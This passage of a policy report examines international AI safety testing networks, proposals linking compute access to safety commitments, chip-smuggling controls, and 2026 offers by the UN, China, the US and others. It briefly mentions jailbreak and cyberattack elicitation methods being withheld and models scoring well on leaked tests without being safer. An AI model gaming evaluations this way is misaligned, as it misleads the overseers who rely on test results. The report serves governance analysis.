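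Another worry is that junior members will translate other people's tests without having a say in them. The second round partly supports this, since the datasets came from Japan and US-based organisations, and Singapore designed the grading guide. But participants did help to refine the definitions and, after discussion, added a "not applicable" label for answers that fitted neither category.

Japan's experience suggests that a member can gain influence by contributing test material. Japan supplied one of the three datasets and translated it into the other languages, so a tester working in Telugu asked about the parentage of someone in Yokohama. Kenya's ten fraud tasks gave it the same kind of influence on a smaller scale, and the African benchmark could give it much more. A country negotiating for a place should therefore ask for the right to propose tests and the money to write them.

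Neither route gives a country much say over how much risk is acceptable. Adan and colleagues think the Network should not take up that question, because it depends more on values than on evidence. A government that wants a say in setting risk thresholds will have to seek it in talks about standards or treaties, where a record of competent testing may help it be taken seriously.

The third concern is that more members will slow the work and leak its methods. Adan and colleagues accept that new members may have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity, and that companies may refuse voluntary testing if they expect the results to be shared widely. Some tests also involve national security. For instance, a good method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack would also be useful to attackers.

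The Network's record modestly supports the worry about speed. Three institutes finished the first round in about two months, while Korea AISI's slides show a four-month plan for the third, which had nine participants. But the third round was also far more complicated. Its members saved time by dividing the analysis among themselves, so the extra people helped even though they added coordination work.

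Leaks are a serious risk for some subjects and a small one for others. The Network put the second round's datasets online for anyone to use, so sharing them with a new member would have added little risk. Canada's institute recommends being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive material on weapons, cyberattacks and jailbreaks. Publishing a test can also make it less reliable, because the questions can end up in training data, and a model may then score well without being safer.

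This suggests opening tests of languages, fraud and privacy to many participants and limiting tests of weapons and advanced hacking to a smaller group. Developing countries would then miss the tests for some of the attacks they are least able to withstand. The smaller group could partly make up for this by promising to tell every member when a model crosses an agreed danger level, without explaining how the testers got it to do so.

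## Proposals that tie access to safety commitments

Since 2023, researchers have proposed terms on which countries could trade safety commitments for access to AI. A complete proposal would specify the benefit, what the recipient commits to in return, who verifies compliance, and what the recipient loses if it breaks the commitment. Few proposals cover all four. Some describe the commitment in detail but hardly mention the benefit, and others do the reverse.

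### Certificates and closed markets

Trager, Harack and colleagues' *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, rather than firms or individual AI projects, for meeting international oversight standards. Each government would therefore have to pass suitable laws and enforce them on its own developers. A summary by the same team, GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, names the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering as models. A country that failed certification could lose valuable trade relationships.

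According to the abstract of *International Governance of Civilian AI*, states could, for example, ban imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries. On that wording, the ban would depend on where the AI comes from, so a clothing exporter in an uncertified country could keep its foreign customers if it used only AI from certified countries, but might lose them if it used a local system. The ban would therefore put most pressure on countries with their own AI developers, and few poor countries have many.

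*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a stronger version of the plan, in which a country must restrict its own trade in AI products with uncertified states before it can qualify. This would harm a poor country much more, because it could lose the imported models its businesses use. The harm from staying out would also increase as membership grew, since every new member would restrict trade with uncertified states.

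*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls for a similar design, in which a coalition of democracies would make access to the world's largest markets conditional on verifiable safety standards and stop uncertified AI agents at a digital border. Neither plan depends on a subsidy; members get to keep trading, which most of them could already do.

### Rewards backed by expulsion

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group, led by the United States and its allies, whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and keep high-risk capabilities from non-members. O'Keefe treats the benefits partly as compensation for the burden of the other two commitments. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them, reserved capacity for running them, training and cash.

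Experts from a central organisation would inspect members, and members would assess each other. Powerful states would also use their intelligence services and police. A country that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe worries that a country might collect chips or model weights and then leave with them, so he wants benefits that remain safe to share even if a recipient defects. Reserved capacity in a foreign data centre meets that requirement better than a shipment of chips.

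In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen (2024) takes up O'Keefe's coalition and asks what the United States could offer without losing its lead. In one of his examples, allies get monitored access to unreleased frontier models and in return act at home to stop the spread of weaponised AI. The United States could limit what it gives away by sharing models one to three generations old, slowing them down, filtering their answers or keeping the power to cut off access. It could also supply compute that can run models but not train them.

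Justen distinguishes these benefits from "power-sharing", such as handing over model weights or a veto over a model's release. He thinks a state might demand a share of power before giving up its own advanced AI programme. Most developing countries have no such programme, so these benefits alone might be enough for them. He also sees a perverse incentive, because a state that expects benefits for slowing down may speed up first to improve its bargaining position.

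Dennis and colleagues think states might need a reward for joining because they may be tempted to benefit from a common standard without following it, and because some may fear that joining would hold back their AI industry. Cloud companies could guard against misuse by classifying what users do with shared compute and checking that nobody is training a high-risk model. Dennis and colleagues compare many possible benefits but do not draft a particular agreement.

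### Commitments without a reward, and access without a price

Scholefield and colleagues draft a treaty that would set a compute threshold, and AI safety institutes would evaluate any model above it during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would examine developers' security and management, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers.

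The paper concludes that benefit sharing and trade are the most promising incentives for joining such a treaty, but the provisions it lists include neither. "Conditional" here means that a developer may continue only if its model passes the audits. A developing country that signed would gain whatever safety the audits produced but would receive no compute.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. Preserving access has some value to countries that rely on those applications, but they would also have access without the agreement.

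*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford, combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what developing countries need to have in place before they can use the benefits. Non-proliferation could be a commitment that recipients make in return for benefits, or it could simply limit which technologies providers share. The second arrangement requires no promise from recipients, because a provider can withhold a dangerous model on its own.

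Later practical recommendations look more like cooperation than exchange. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) suggested that India use its supercomputers to give partner countries compute credits, host multilingual models and train government teams. Signatories would commit to open-weight models, representative datasets and responsible licensing. The safety standards would be built into the shared resources, and partners would not earn credits by performing services such as cargo inspection.

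Two later documents also focus on what providers should do. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, including Trager, 2026) asks the G7 for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends controlled cross-border flows of compute, algorithms and data so that developing countries can catch up.

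### Two fuller bargains from 2026

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) proposes negotiating safety commitments and access to AI together at the UN. States would accept a narrow set of binding rules on loss of control over frontier systems and on their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The same deal would give them regional computing facilities, publicly funded open models and help adapting open models. National governments would keep control of everything else, from data policy to rules on deployment. Stauffacher argues that most nations will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them".

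The UN's scientific panel would keep the threshold for these rules up to date. Stauffacher does not say who would inspect data centres under this bargain or what a country would lose by cheating.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) is much more specific about enforcement. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants chips that can prove how their owners have used them. They would record large training runs in a signed log and check in with an authority at set intervals. A chip that missed a check-in would lose some of its abilities but keep working. Development banks or special funds could subsidise the first such chips for health systems, farm advice and schools in developing countries.

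Regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur would verify the logs and settle disputes. A country in breach would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If the breach continued, the country would lose its certification, and after serious or repeated violations it could lose access to shared compute and face export controls. Much of this depends on immature technology. Gomes acknowledges that proving how much compute a training run used, without exposing the model, remains a research problem at scale.

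| Proposal | Benefit offered | Commitment asked | Who checks | What a violator loses | Role of developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Trade with certified countries | National AI rules that meet international standards | International AI Organization | Export markets, and AI imports in the stronger version | Applicants for certification |
| O'Keefe | Model access, reserved capacity, training or cash | Frontier regulation and non-proliferation | Central experts, fellow members, powerful states | Frontier hardware and software | Help to shape the benefits and the whole package |
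| Justen | Monitored models, money, security, seats at the table | Safe development and non-proliferation | An international body or the parties themselves | Access that Washington can revoke | Mostly recipients |
| Dennis and colleagues | Compute, models or money | Joining international safety efforts | Open, though cloud companies could monitor use | The conditional benefit | Representation in the talks |
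| Scholefield and colleagues | None in the treaty's provisions | Audits of models above a threshold | AI safety institutes and private auditors | No stated penalty for a state | Possible members |
| Stauffacher | Help with open models, regional compute | Binding rules on extreme risks | No inspector named | No stated penalty | Negotiators of both sides of the deal |
| Gomes | Subsidised chips and shared compute | Logged training runs and regular check-ins | The chips, regional authorities, a multilateral body | Certification, then shared compute and possibly chip imports | Run the regional checks |

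O'Keefe says that likely recipients should be "in the driver's seat" when members decide on benefits, and should help shape the overall package from the beginning. The United States and its allies would still have the power to expel members, because they control the chips. He also leaves open whether only democracies could join, a restriction that would shut out many of the countries he hopes to attract.

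Gomes's proposal gives developing countries the strongest position because their own regional bodies would do the checking. Without such bodies, he warns, they would get verification systems they "can use but cannot govern". *Voice and Access in AI* proposes a "participatory architecture" alongside safety assurance for a similar reason. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who helped write the Oxford framework, have the same worry about the word "sharing", which they say may mirror dependency.

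### How much the commitment would restrict

How burdensome a safety commitment is depends heavily on its compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues report that proposed treaties set vastly different thresholds. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would regulate models trained with more than 10²¹ operations, while Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10²⁴. Stauffacher proposes one between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, combined with evidence that the model is well beyond earlier ones.

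On the earlier assumptions about an H100 chip, 10²¹ operations take about 700 GPU-hours, so the strictest rule would cover many university projects. 10²⁴ operations take about 690,000 GPU-hours, so a country that received a million GPU-hours could train a model that needed a licence under Trager's plan.

Under Stauffacher's rule, the same grant would be far below the threshold. The country would give up almost nothing by signing, but the provider would also gain little. To justify the grant, the agreement would have to require something else, such as action against smugglers or supervision of foreign-owned data centres.

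### One grant as a reward and as a threat

A hypothetical country with a busy port would spend $1.5 million a year complying with a safety agreement, mainly on customs inspectors and a small regulator. The compute at stake is a million GPU-hours a year, worth $2.5 million at the commercial price assumed earlier.

Under a reward design, the country has no grant today and gets one if it joins. Under an exclusion design, it already receives the grant without conditions, and the providers announce that they will stop supplying countries outside the agreement. The table compares the country's position after each choice with its position today.

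| Design | Stays out | Joins | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No change | $1 million better off | $1 million |
| Exclusion | $2.5 million worse off | $1.5 million worse off | $1 million |

A reward for joining and an equal threat for refusing give a country the same incentive to join, but the country gains from the reward and loses from the threat. A government could quite easily defend a reward-based agreement to its parliament. It would have to present a threat-based agreement as the lesser of two losses, and might look for ways to comply as little as possible.

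A reward costs the providers $2.5 million a year in new spending for every such country that accepts, while a threat that works needs no new spending because they continue the old grant. If the threat fails, they save the grant money but lose the country's cooperation and probably its goodwill.

Suppose the members also ban some of the country's exports, costing it $4 million a year. The advantage of joining rises from $1 million to $5 million. The country would then join even if compliance cost $6 million a year, and it would end up $6 million worse off than before anyone proposed the agreement. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could coerce poorer ones into harmful deals in this way.

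A rival provider could undermine either plan. If it offered $2 million worth of compute to countries that stayed out, the port country would refuse the reward and ignore the threat to its grant. The export ban would still work unless the rival also bought the exports. O'Keefe expects competition from Chinese technology aid with fewer conditions, which is a reason to make the benefits in his plan generous.

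A reward can also become a threat as the country comes to depend on it. When the agreement comes up for renewal, a country that joined for a reward is now in the exclusion row of the table. It could protect itself by negotiating a long notice period before any cut-off.

### Safety testing in the proposals

Most of the detailed proposals treat testing as a duty. O'Keefe proposes that developers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, and Scholefield and colleagues propose that safety institutes test them for these capabilities during development. A country with no frontier developers would have little to submit to these tests.

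Justen's proposal comes closest to using a role in testing as a bargaining good. One of his "seats at the table" is an invitation for other states to add their own tests to those that American frontier models must undergo. A government worried about how well safeguards work in Kiswahili or Telugu could value that more than a modest grant of compute. Adding a test still falls short of joint testing, because the American side could run it alone and decide what to do about the result. Justen says a seat with real decision-making power would amount to sharing power.

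Gomes and Stauffacher both propose help with testing capacity. Gomes wants investment in national institutions that can attack models to find their weaknesses and audit the chips' logs. Stauffacher would make training in model evaluation a permanent part of development aid, and would leave common testing methods to voluntary cooperation. Scholefield and colleagues also report a proposal for regional safety institutes to support countries without their own. None of these proposals makes access to an unreleased model for an African or Asian institute a condition of an agreement, so a country that wants such access would have to add it to the draft.

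### The argument for linking access to safety

The case for an exchange rests on four premises:

1. Cooperation on AI safety needs states outside the frontier.
2. Those states will not join for the sake of safety alone.
3. Access to compute, models or testing would change their choice.
4. The providers gain enough from their participation to pay for it.

All four have to hold for the same country and the same commitment.

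The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Stauffacher cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belonged to none of the major AI governance initiatives in 2024, but the count doesn't show whether they refused to join or were never invited. Kenya joined the testing Network and did useful work there, so some governments see enough value in cooperation itself. However, joining the Network required much less of Kenya than policing chip shipments would.

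Falling prices weaken the third premise, except where the offer is a frontier model or a chip under export controls. Gomes reports that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The fourth premise depends on the providers' own interests, and O'Keefe concedes that the large budget his plan would need is not guaranteed.

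### When states outside the frontier matter

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because few developing countries could build a frontier model. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Gomes cites, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing performance in large clusters and China about 15 per cent. Other countries had the remaining tenth, much of it in rich countries.

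Some agreements could start without developing countries. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in frontier development between a leader and a follower. The pause can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. The modelled pause does not require a third country. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that NATO's members and China sign first, and Scholefield and colleagues name only the United States and China as essential to their treaty.

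Chip smuggling is a stronger reason to include others. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100s and H200s in about eight months, using false papers to hide their destination. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough that running them together could reach California's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations in roughly 18 months.

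The clearest way a poor country can contribute to frontier safety is by helping to stop chip smuggling, if it lies on a plausible smuggling route. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends tougher action against smuggling into China and using chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states". It warns that dropping controls on most other countries would let large-scale smuggling continue.

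Chips that report their own use or location could make port inspections less important. But Gomes acknowledges that hardware already in circulation lacks the mechanisms he proposes, and his plan would apply first to newly made chips. Inspectors would still have to look for years' worth of older chips. Governments would also have to let the new chips report from their territory, so the technology would still require their cooperation.

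Data-centre hosting matters in fewer countries. In a 2024 survey by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, which Gomes cites, only 39 countries hosted a major public cloud region, and only 30 of those had regions with AI chips. A developer facing strict rules at home could rent capacity in one of these countries, or build a data centre in another country where power is cheap. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends that the United States keep partnering with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres, with safeguards to stop them overtaking it in AI compute.

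How much a host country's commitment adds depends partly on who owns the data centre. If an American company runs it, the US government can order the company to identify its customers and report large training runs, wherever the data centre is. The host's cooperation matters much more if a local or state-owned company controls the chips, or if inspectors need to enter the site. Many developing countries have neither kind of data centre, so a promise to supervise one would add little for now.

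A safety standard for training only has to bind the few countries where training takes place, but a standard for products puts more pressure on companies with each large market that enforces it, so India or Brazil could influence companies far more than a small state could alone. Small states can add to that pressure by adopting the same standard together, and a global agreement like Stauffacher's would also need them for legitimacy.

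A country may gain access to technology by contributing factories or minerals, but these contributions help to produce AI and do not in themselves make it safer. The Philippines, for example, contributes assembly to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026).

Countering misuse of open-weight models seems to require almost every country's help, because criminals can run a small model on ordinary hardware anywhere. Compute controls can do little about this. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that physical containment becomes ineffective as algorithms improve and dangerous capability needs less compute. Helping cybercrime police would address this problem better than granting GPU-hours, and a provider might reasonably offer that help without conditions.

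The premise currently holds for perhaps a few dozen states, for different reasons in each, but that number is likely to grow. Gan finds that as compute expands during a pause, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. Even if monitoring costs half as much, the pause in Gan's model lasts only until about the 32nd month. The same growth would bring countries outside the agreement closer to the frontier, and *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects that signatories would press every state able to host frontier development to sign. A provider planning for a long agreement would do well to approach countries with cheap power and large data-centre plans early, before they can demand much more in return.

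## What governments and the United Nations have offered

Since 2024, governments and the UN have made several offers, but few resemble the researchers' bargains. Leaders usually announce these offers at summits, where "access" or "partnership" can mean anything from a training course to a supply of chips. A useful comparison covers what a developing country would receive, how much money or compute the provider has committed, and what the country would have to do in return.

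### The UN's proposed fund and network

The UN's plan for subsidised compute goes back to *Governing AI for Humanity* (*治理人工智能，助力造福人类*, 2024), a report by its High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body, a group of experts convened by Secretary-General António Guterres, recommended a Global Fund for AI that would collect money and in-kind contributions from public and private sources. A cloud company could therefore contribute GPU-hours instead of cash. The fund would use these contributions to provide datasets, tools for testing models, and shared compute for training and fine-tuning.

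The experts also recommended a network of training centres, which would teach officials how to govern AI and provide compute to researchers who lacked it at home. They justified both ideas by citing the UN's development goals and the gap between countries. They did not suggest that a country should have to adopt a safety standard or police chip shipments before it could benefit.

At India's AI summit in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund. Shared equally among the Group of 77's 134 members, that would be about $22 million each. Spent entirely on compute at $2.50 per GPU-hour, each share would buy about 9 million GPU-hours, roughly the total India had approved for its 237 domestic projects by August. That would be far more than a small island state could use but would make little difference to India. The fund would also have to pay for data and testing tools. Contributions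 would be voluntary, and in July 2026 Schoemaker still described the UN's recommendations on the fund as forthcoming.

The network seems to be further along than the fund. Schoemaker reports that Guterres pointed to a "nascent" capacity-building network in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) describes a forum there on the same day, with representatives from several member institutions of a Global AI Capacity Development Network, which appears to be the same network. Training centres can start work with their existing staff and budgets, without waiting for contributions as a fund must.

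### The Geneva Dialogue

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, recorded delegations' calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. They also stressed that developing countries need the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as access to it. Their summary does not commit anyone to funding these measures.

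More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This ranking fits the premise that many governments would want something besides safety in return for joining an agreement. It is weak evidence, though, because the governments included rich ones and were ranking themes for a meeting, which is much easier than choosing between a safety rule and a cluster of chips.

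Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. The European Union came closer to discussing joint testing. According to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*, the EU said countries need the skills and systems to evaluate and question AI, and warned that models trained on few languages can give less accurate and more expensive answers in others. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption and economic growth.

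The South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, identified the meeting's main weakness when its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) called for financing and measurable progress to back multilateral commitments. Several participants at a private discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues took a more favourable view, and more than one thought the Geneva meeting had given governments of the global South their first genuine chance to shape AI governance. The chance may be brief, since the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

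Some of the people who control compute were also in Geneva that week, for the first meeting of the AI for Good Global Commission on 8 July. The commission, a new body of about 44 members, brings the leaders of countries such as Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. It made its priority the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Internet connections make poor bargaining goods, although they are a sensible priority for development.

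### What India's summit produced

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and made wider access to AI one of its main themes. About ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. In it, they took note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading access to basic AI resources. The declaration does not set a number of GPU-hours or a date for supplying them.

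The summit also produced a proposal for Maitri (Sanskrit for "friendship"), a platform through which countries would share AI resources. It could become a pooled compute scheme if some members contributed machines and the others agreed on how to divide the computing time. India would be an obvious first contributor, since many of the chips in its domestic portal were unused that month. To make the platform a bargaining good, contributors would also have to set conditions for joining, which are awkward to raise when the proposal is framed as a friendly appeal to share.

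The declaration's main idea on testing was a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. A small regulator could save months of work by using tests others have written, but the collection does not include access to closed models.

In New Delhi, AI companies made a separate set of voluntary commitments to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to strengthen evaluation in more languages and local settings. The second commitment addresses the failures that joint tests found in Kiswahili and Telugu, but the companies would decide how to meet it. A company can test its own model in Telugu without inviting an Indian institute to check the result.

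### China's cooperation organisation

China has offered developing countries training, software and membership of the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among them. The founders included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, plus Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

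Eight more countries signed the agreement at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. China had just become the first to ratify the agreement and was still working to get the organisation running (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

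Capacity-building is the first priority of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say the organisation will work through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. It will also match countries that need technology with countries that can supply it, and encourage members to build open-source software together. The report does not specify an amount of compute or describe a programme of joint safety tests. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists greater access to AI technologies and services among the organisation's aims. This could include compute, but it could equally mean cheaper access to Chinese chatbots.

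The firmest numbers come from Xi Jinping's speech the next day, summarised in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). Over five years, China will give developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars and let 30 countries use MAZU, its AI weather-warning system. It will also develop centres for applying AI with six regional organisations, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Divided among the Group of 77, the training offer is about seven places per country per year. Kenya seems to have staffed its part of two joint tests with four people, so seven places could matter to a small country if the courses taught safety evaluation, but Xi did not say what they would teach.

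China's main economic planning agency also published an action plan for AI cooperation, whose eight areas include "intelligent computing" and security governance. Neither area has a budget yet, so recipients can't plan projects around them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, had already invited organisations around the world to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarks. Tanner and colleagues report that it launched this initiative in Geneva in July. The initiative could lead to the kind of pooled testing described earlier, and Chinese laboratories could contribute knowledge of the open-weight models that many poorer countries use.

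China says it asks for very little in return. Sun and Zhou report that joining will not affect a member's cooperation with third parties or impose unnecessary constraints on its AI development. The word "unnecessary" allows for some constraints, but the statement is fairly clearly meant to reassure governments that worry about losing American chips.

China can still gain a great deal without writing a condition into the agreement. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes the organisation as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She thinks the offer will attract governments that can't afford frontier American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. She also points out that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies achieved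 little, and says she would need to see a wider range of countries join before believing in this one.

### Pax Silica and the American export programme

The American offer concentrates on trade. Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. They included Argentina, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Kazakhstan and Panama, but no African state. India and the Philippines had already signed, according to Fortune (2026).

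The US government controls chip sales through export licences, which it can grant to countries outside the Pax Silica coalition or refuse to members. Membership may well help a country to get a licence, but the coalition's founding declaration is non-binding, and signing it does not entitle a country to any chips. Schoemaker's claim that Pax Silica already decides who may buy the compute on which the AI market runs is therefore probably too strong.

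The coalition does have some money. In July 2026 the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth $1 million to $50 million each, or $3 million to $150 million in total. The money will pay for a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds up their shipment. A pilot will connect the platform to the systems of Panama's ports and customs authorities, and other members may follow if the pilot works.

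The Panama pilot is the official offer closest to the port bargain described earlier. Customs officers with a reliable record of each shipment's origin could more easily spot chips shipped under false papers. In return for cooperating, Panama would get faster trade, which may be worth more to a canal economy than GPU-hours. However, the pilot's stated purpose is to secure supply chains, and Tanner and colleagues' description of the platform does not mention inspections for smuggled chips or any AI safety rule. Washington could add such a duty later, but it would have to consider how much more Panama would want for searching containers than for sharing data.

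The American AI Exports Program is more about selling compute than sharing it. President Trump created it by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, guarantees and insurance. One of the order's stated aims is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

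A developing country could get a cheaper loan through the programme, as it could from a development bank. But companies choose the customers, and they will usually prefer governments that can pay. Sellers must also comply with American export controls, which limit who may use the chips and where. Buyers therefore have to meet some security terms, which protect American technology but would not oblige them to test models or regulate AI at home. The programme is mainly commercial promotion, and taxpayers support it because it also has a strategic aim.

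### Access for "trusted partners"

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export-control decision. In reply to parliamentary questions, the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed that the decision had abruptly cut off Dutch and other European users, and that Europe had no say in it and no right of appeal.

G7 leaders met in Évian three days later and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. France had invited South Korea and four developing countries, Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya, to take part in the summit's discussions. Tanner and colleagues list child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and AI infrastructure among the summit's subjects, but do not mention any agreement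 on who the trusted partners would be or how to decide which countries qualify.

Access to closed frontier models was already a strong bargaining good, and it became stronger in June, when governments saw that the US government could cut off their access.

How the G7 defines a trusted partner would determine whether a country could gain access by committing to safety. If the term means a country that keeps models secure, stops criminals from misusing them and reports incidents, a government could earn access by improving its safety rules. If it means a military or political ally, Kenya could have the best AI regulator in Africa and still not qualify. The G7 could also admit only allies with good security, in which case a safety commitment would be necessary but not enough.

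### The September statement on frontier AI

On 22 September 2026, the day before the Security Council met on AI, the Dutch government published *A call for control of frontier AI models*. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed it, along with the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries. The signatories want companies to test their models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents.

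In a request that bears directly on joint testing, the signatories say that countries in every region should have access to the scientific expertise and trusted evaluation they need to judge AI. They also suggest a new international body that could set standards, check compliance and convene states when AI passes agreed thresholds. They do not ask poorer countries to accept the standards before getting access.

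The phrase "access to trusted evaluation" can cover a lot or very little. Norway could satisfy it by emailing Zambia a test report, or rich countries could pay for a regional testing facility in southern Africa with its own staff and early access to models. Zambian officials would learn something about the model from the report, but only the facility would let Zambians choose the tests. If the statement leads to a negotiation, developing countries should ask how many posts, and which languages and models, each region would get.

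More importantly, the states with the most to share did not sign, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India. The members of the international testing Network that did not sign include Britain, which coordinates it, and the United States, whose companies hold most of the closed frontier models. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to models before release. Other governments would need the developers' agreement, and probably Washington's, to get similar access.

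The signatories have some power of their own. The European Union already requires developers who sell the most capable general-purpose models in its market to evaluate them. It could share what it learns, or pay for African and Asian specialists to work in its AI Office. Another opportunity may come soon. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large rich and developing economies. He could use the September statement as a draft of the testing clause, if he can persuade some of the absentees to accept it.

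### What access depends on

The table sorts the offers by their stated terms.

| Offer | What a developing country would get | Amount committed | What it would do in return | What access depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN fund | Compute, data and testing tools | Only a target, $3 billion | Nothing stated | Unconditional |
| UN network | Training and use of other centres' machines | No fixed amount | Nothing stated | Unconditional |
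| New Delhi summit | Shared tests, and shared resources through Maitri if countries build it | No fixed amount | Nothing binding | Unconditional |
| China's organisation and pledges | Training, software and help finding suppliers | 5,000 training places; weather warnings for 30 countries | Sign the agreement, for membership | Unconditional on paper |
| Pax Silica | Supply-chain partnership, faster shipping | $3 million to $150 million, for a tracking platform | Cooperate on supply chains | Political alignment |
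| American export programme | Cheaper finance for American AI | Varies by package | Buy the package and follow export controls | A sale, with alignment as an aim |
| G7 "trusted partner" access | Leading American models | Still under discussion | Not yet defined | Probably alignment, possibly safety |
| September statement | Trusted evaluation in every region | None | Nothing required for access | Unconditional |

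None of these offers clearly makes compute or a place in safety testing conditional on a safety commitment. Only trusted-partner access might, depending on a definition the G7 has not settled.

The offers from the UN and the New Delhi signatories are grouped as unconditional mostly because they name no duty that a recipient would have to perform. This could change once money arrives, because donors to a voluntary fund can set conditions for their contributions. A large donor might insist that only countries with an AI safety law receive compute, which would turn the UN's fund into a safety bargain without changing its basic design.

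China's entry in the table is based on its officials' descriptions of the offer. How China treats members that disagree with it would be better evidence. If a country buys American chips or votes against China at the UN and still gets its training places, the offer is unconditional in practice too. Xi's speech also asked countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI, which sounds like a criticism of American export controls. Members might feel some pressure to repeat this position, although he did not make it a condition of any of the training.

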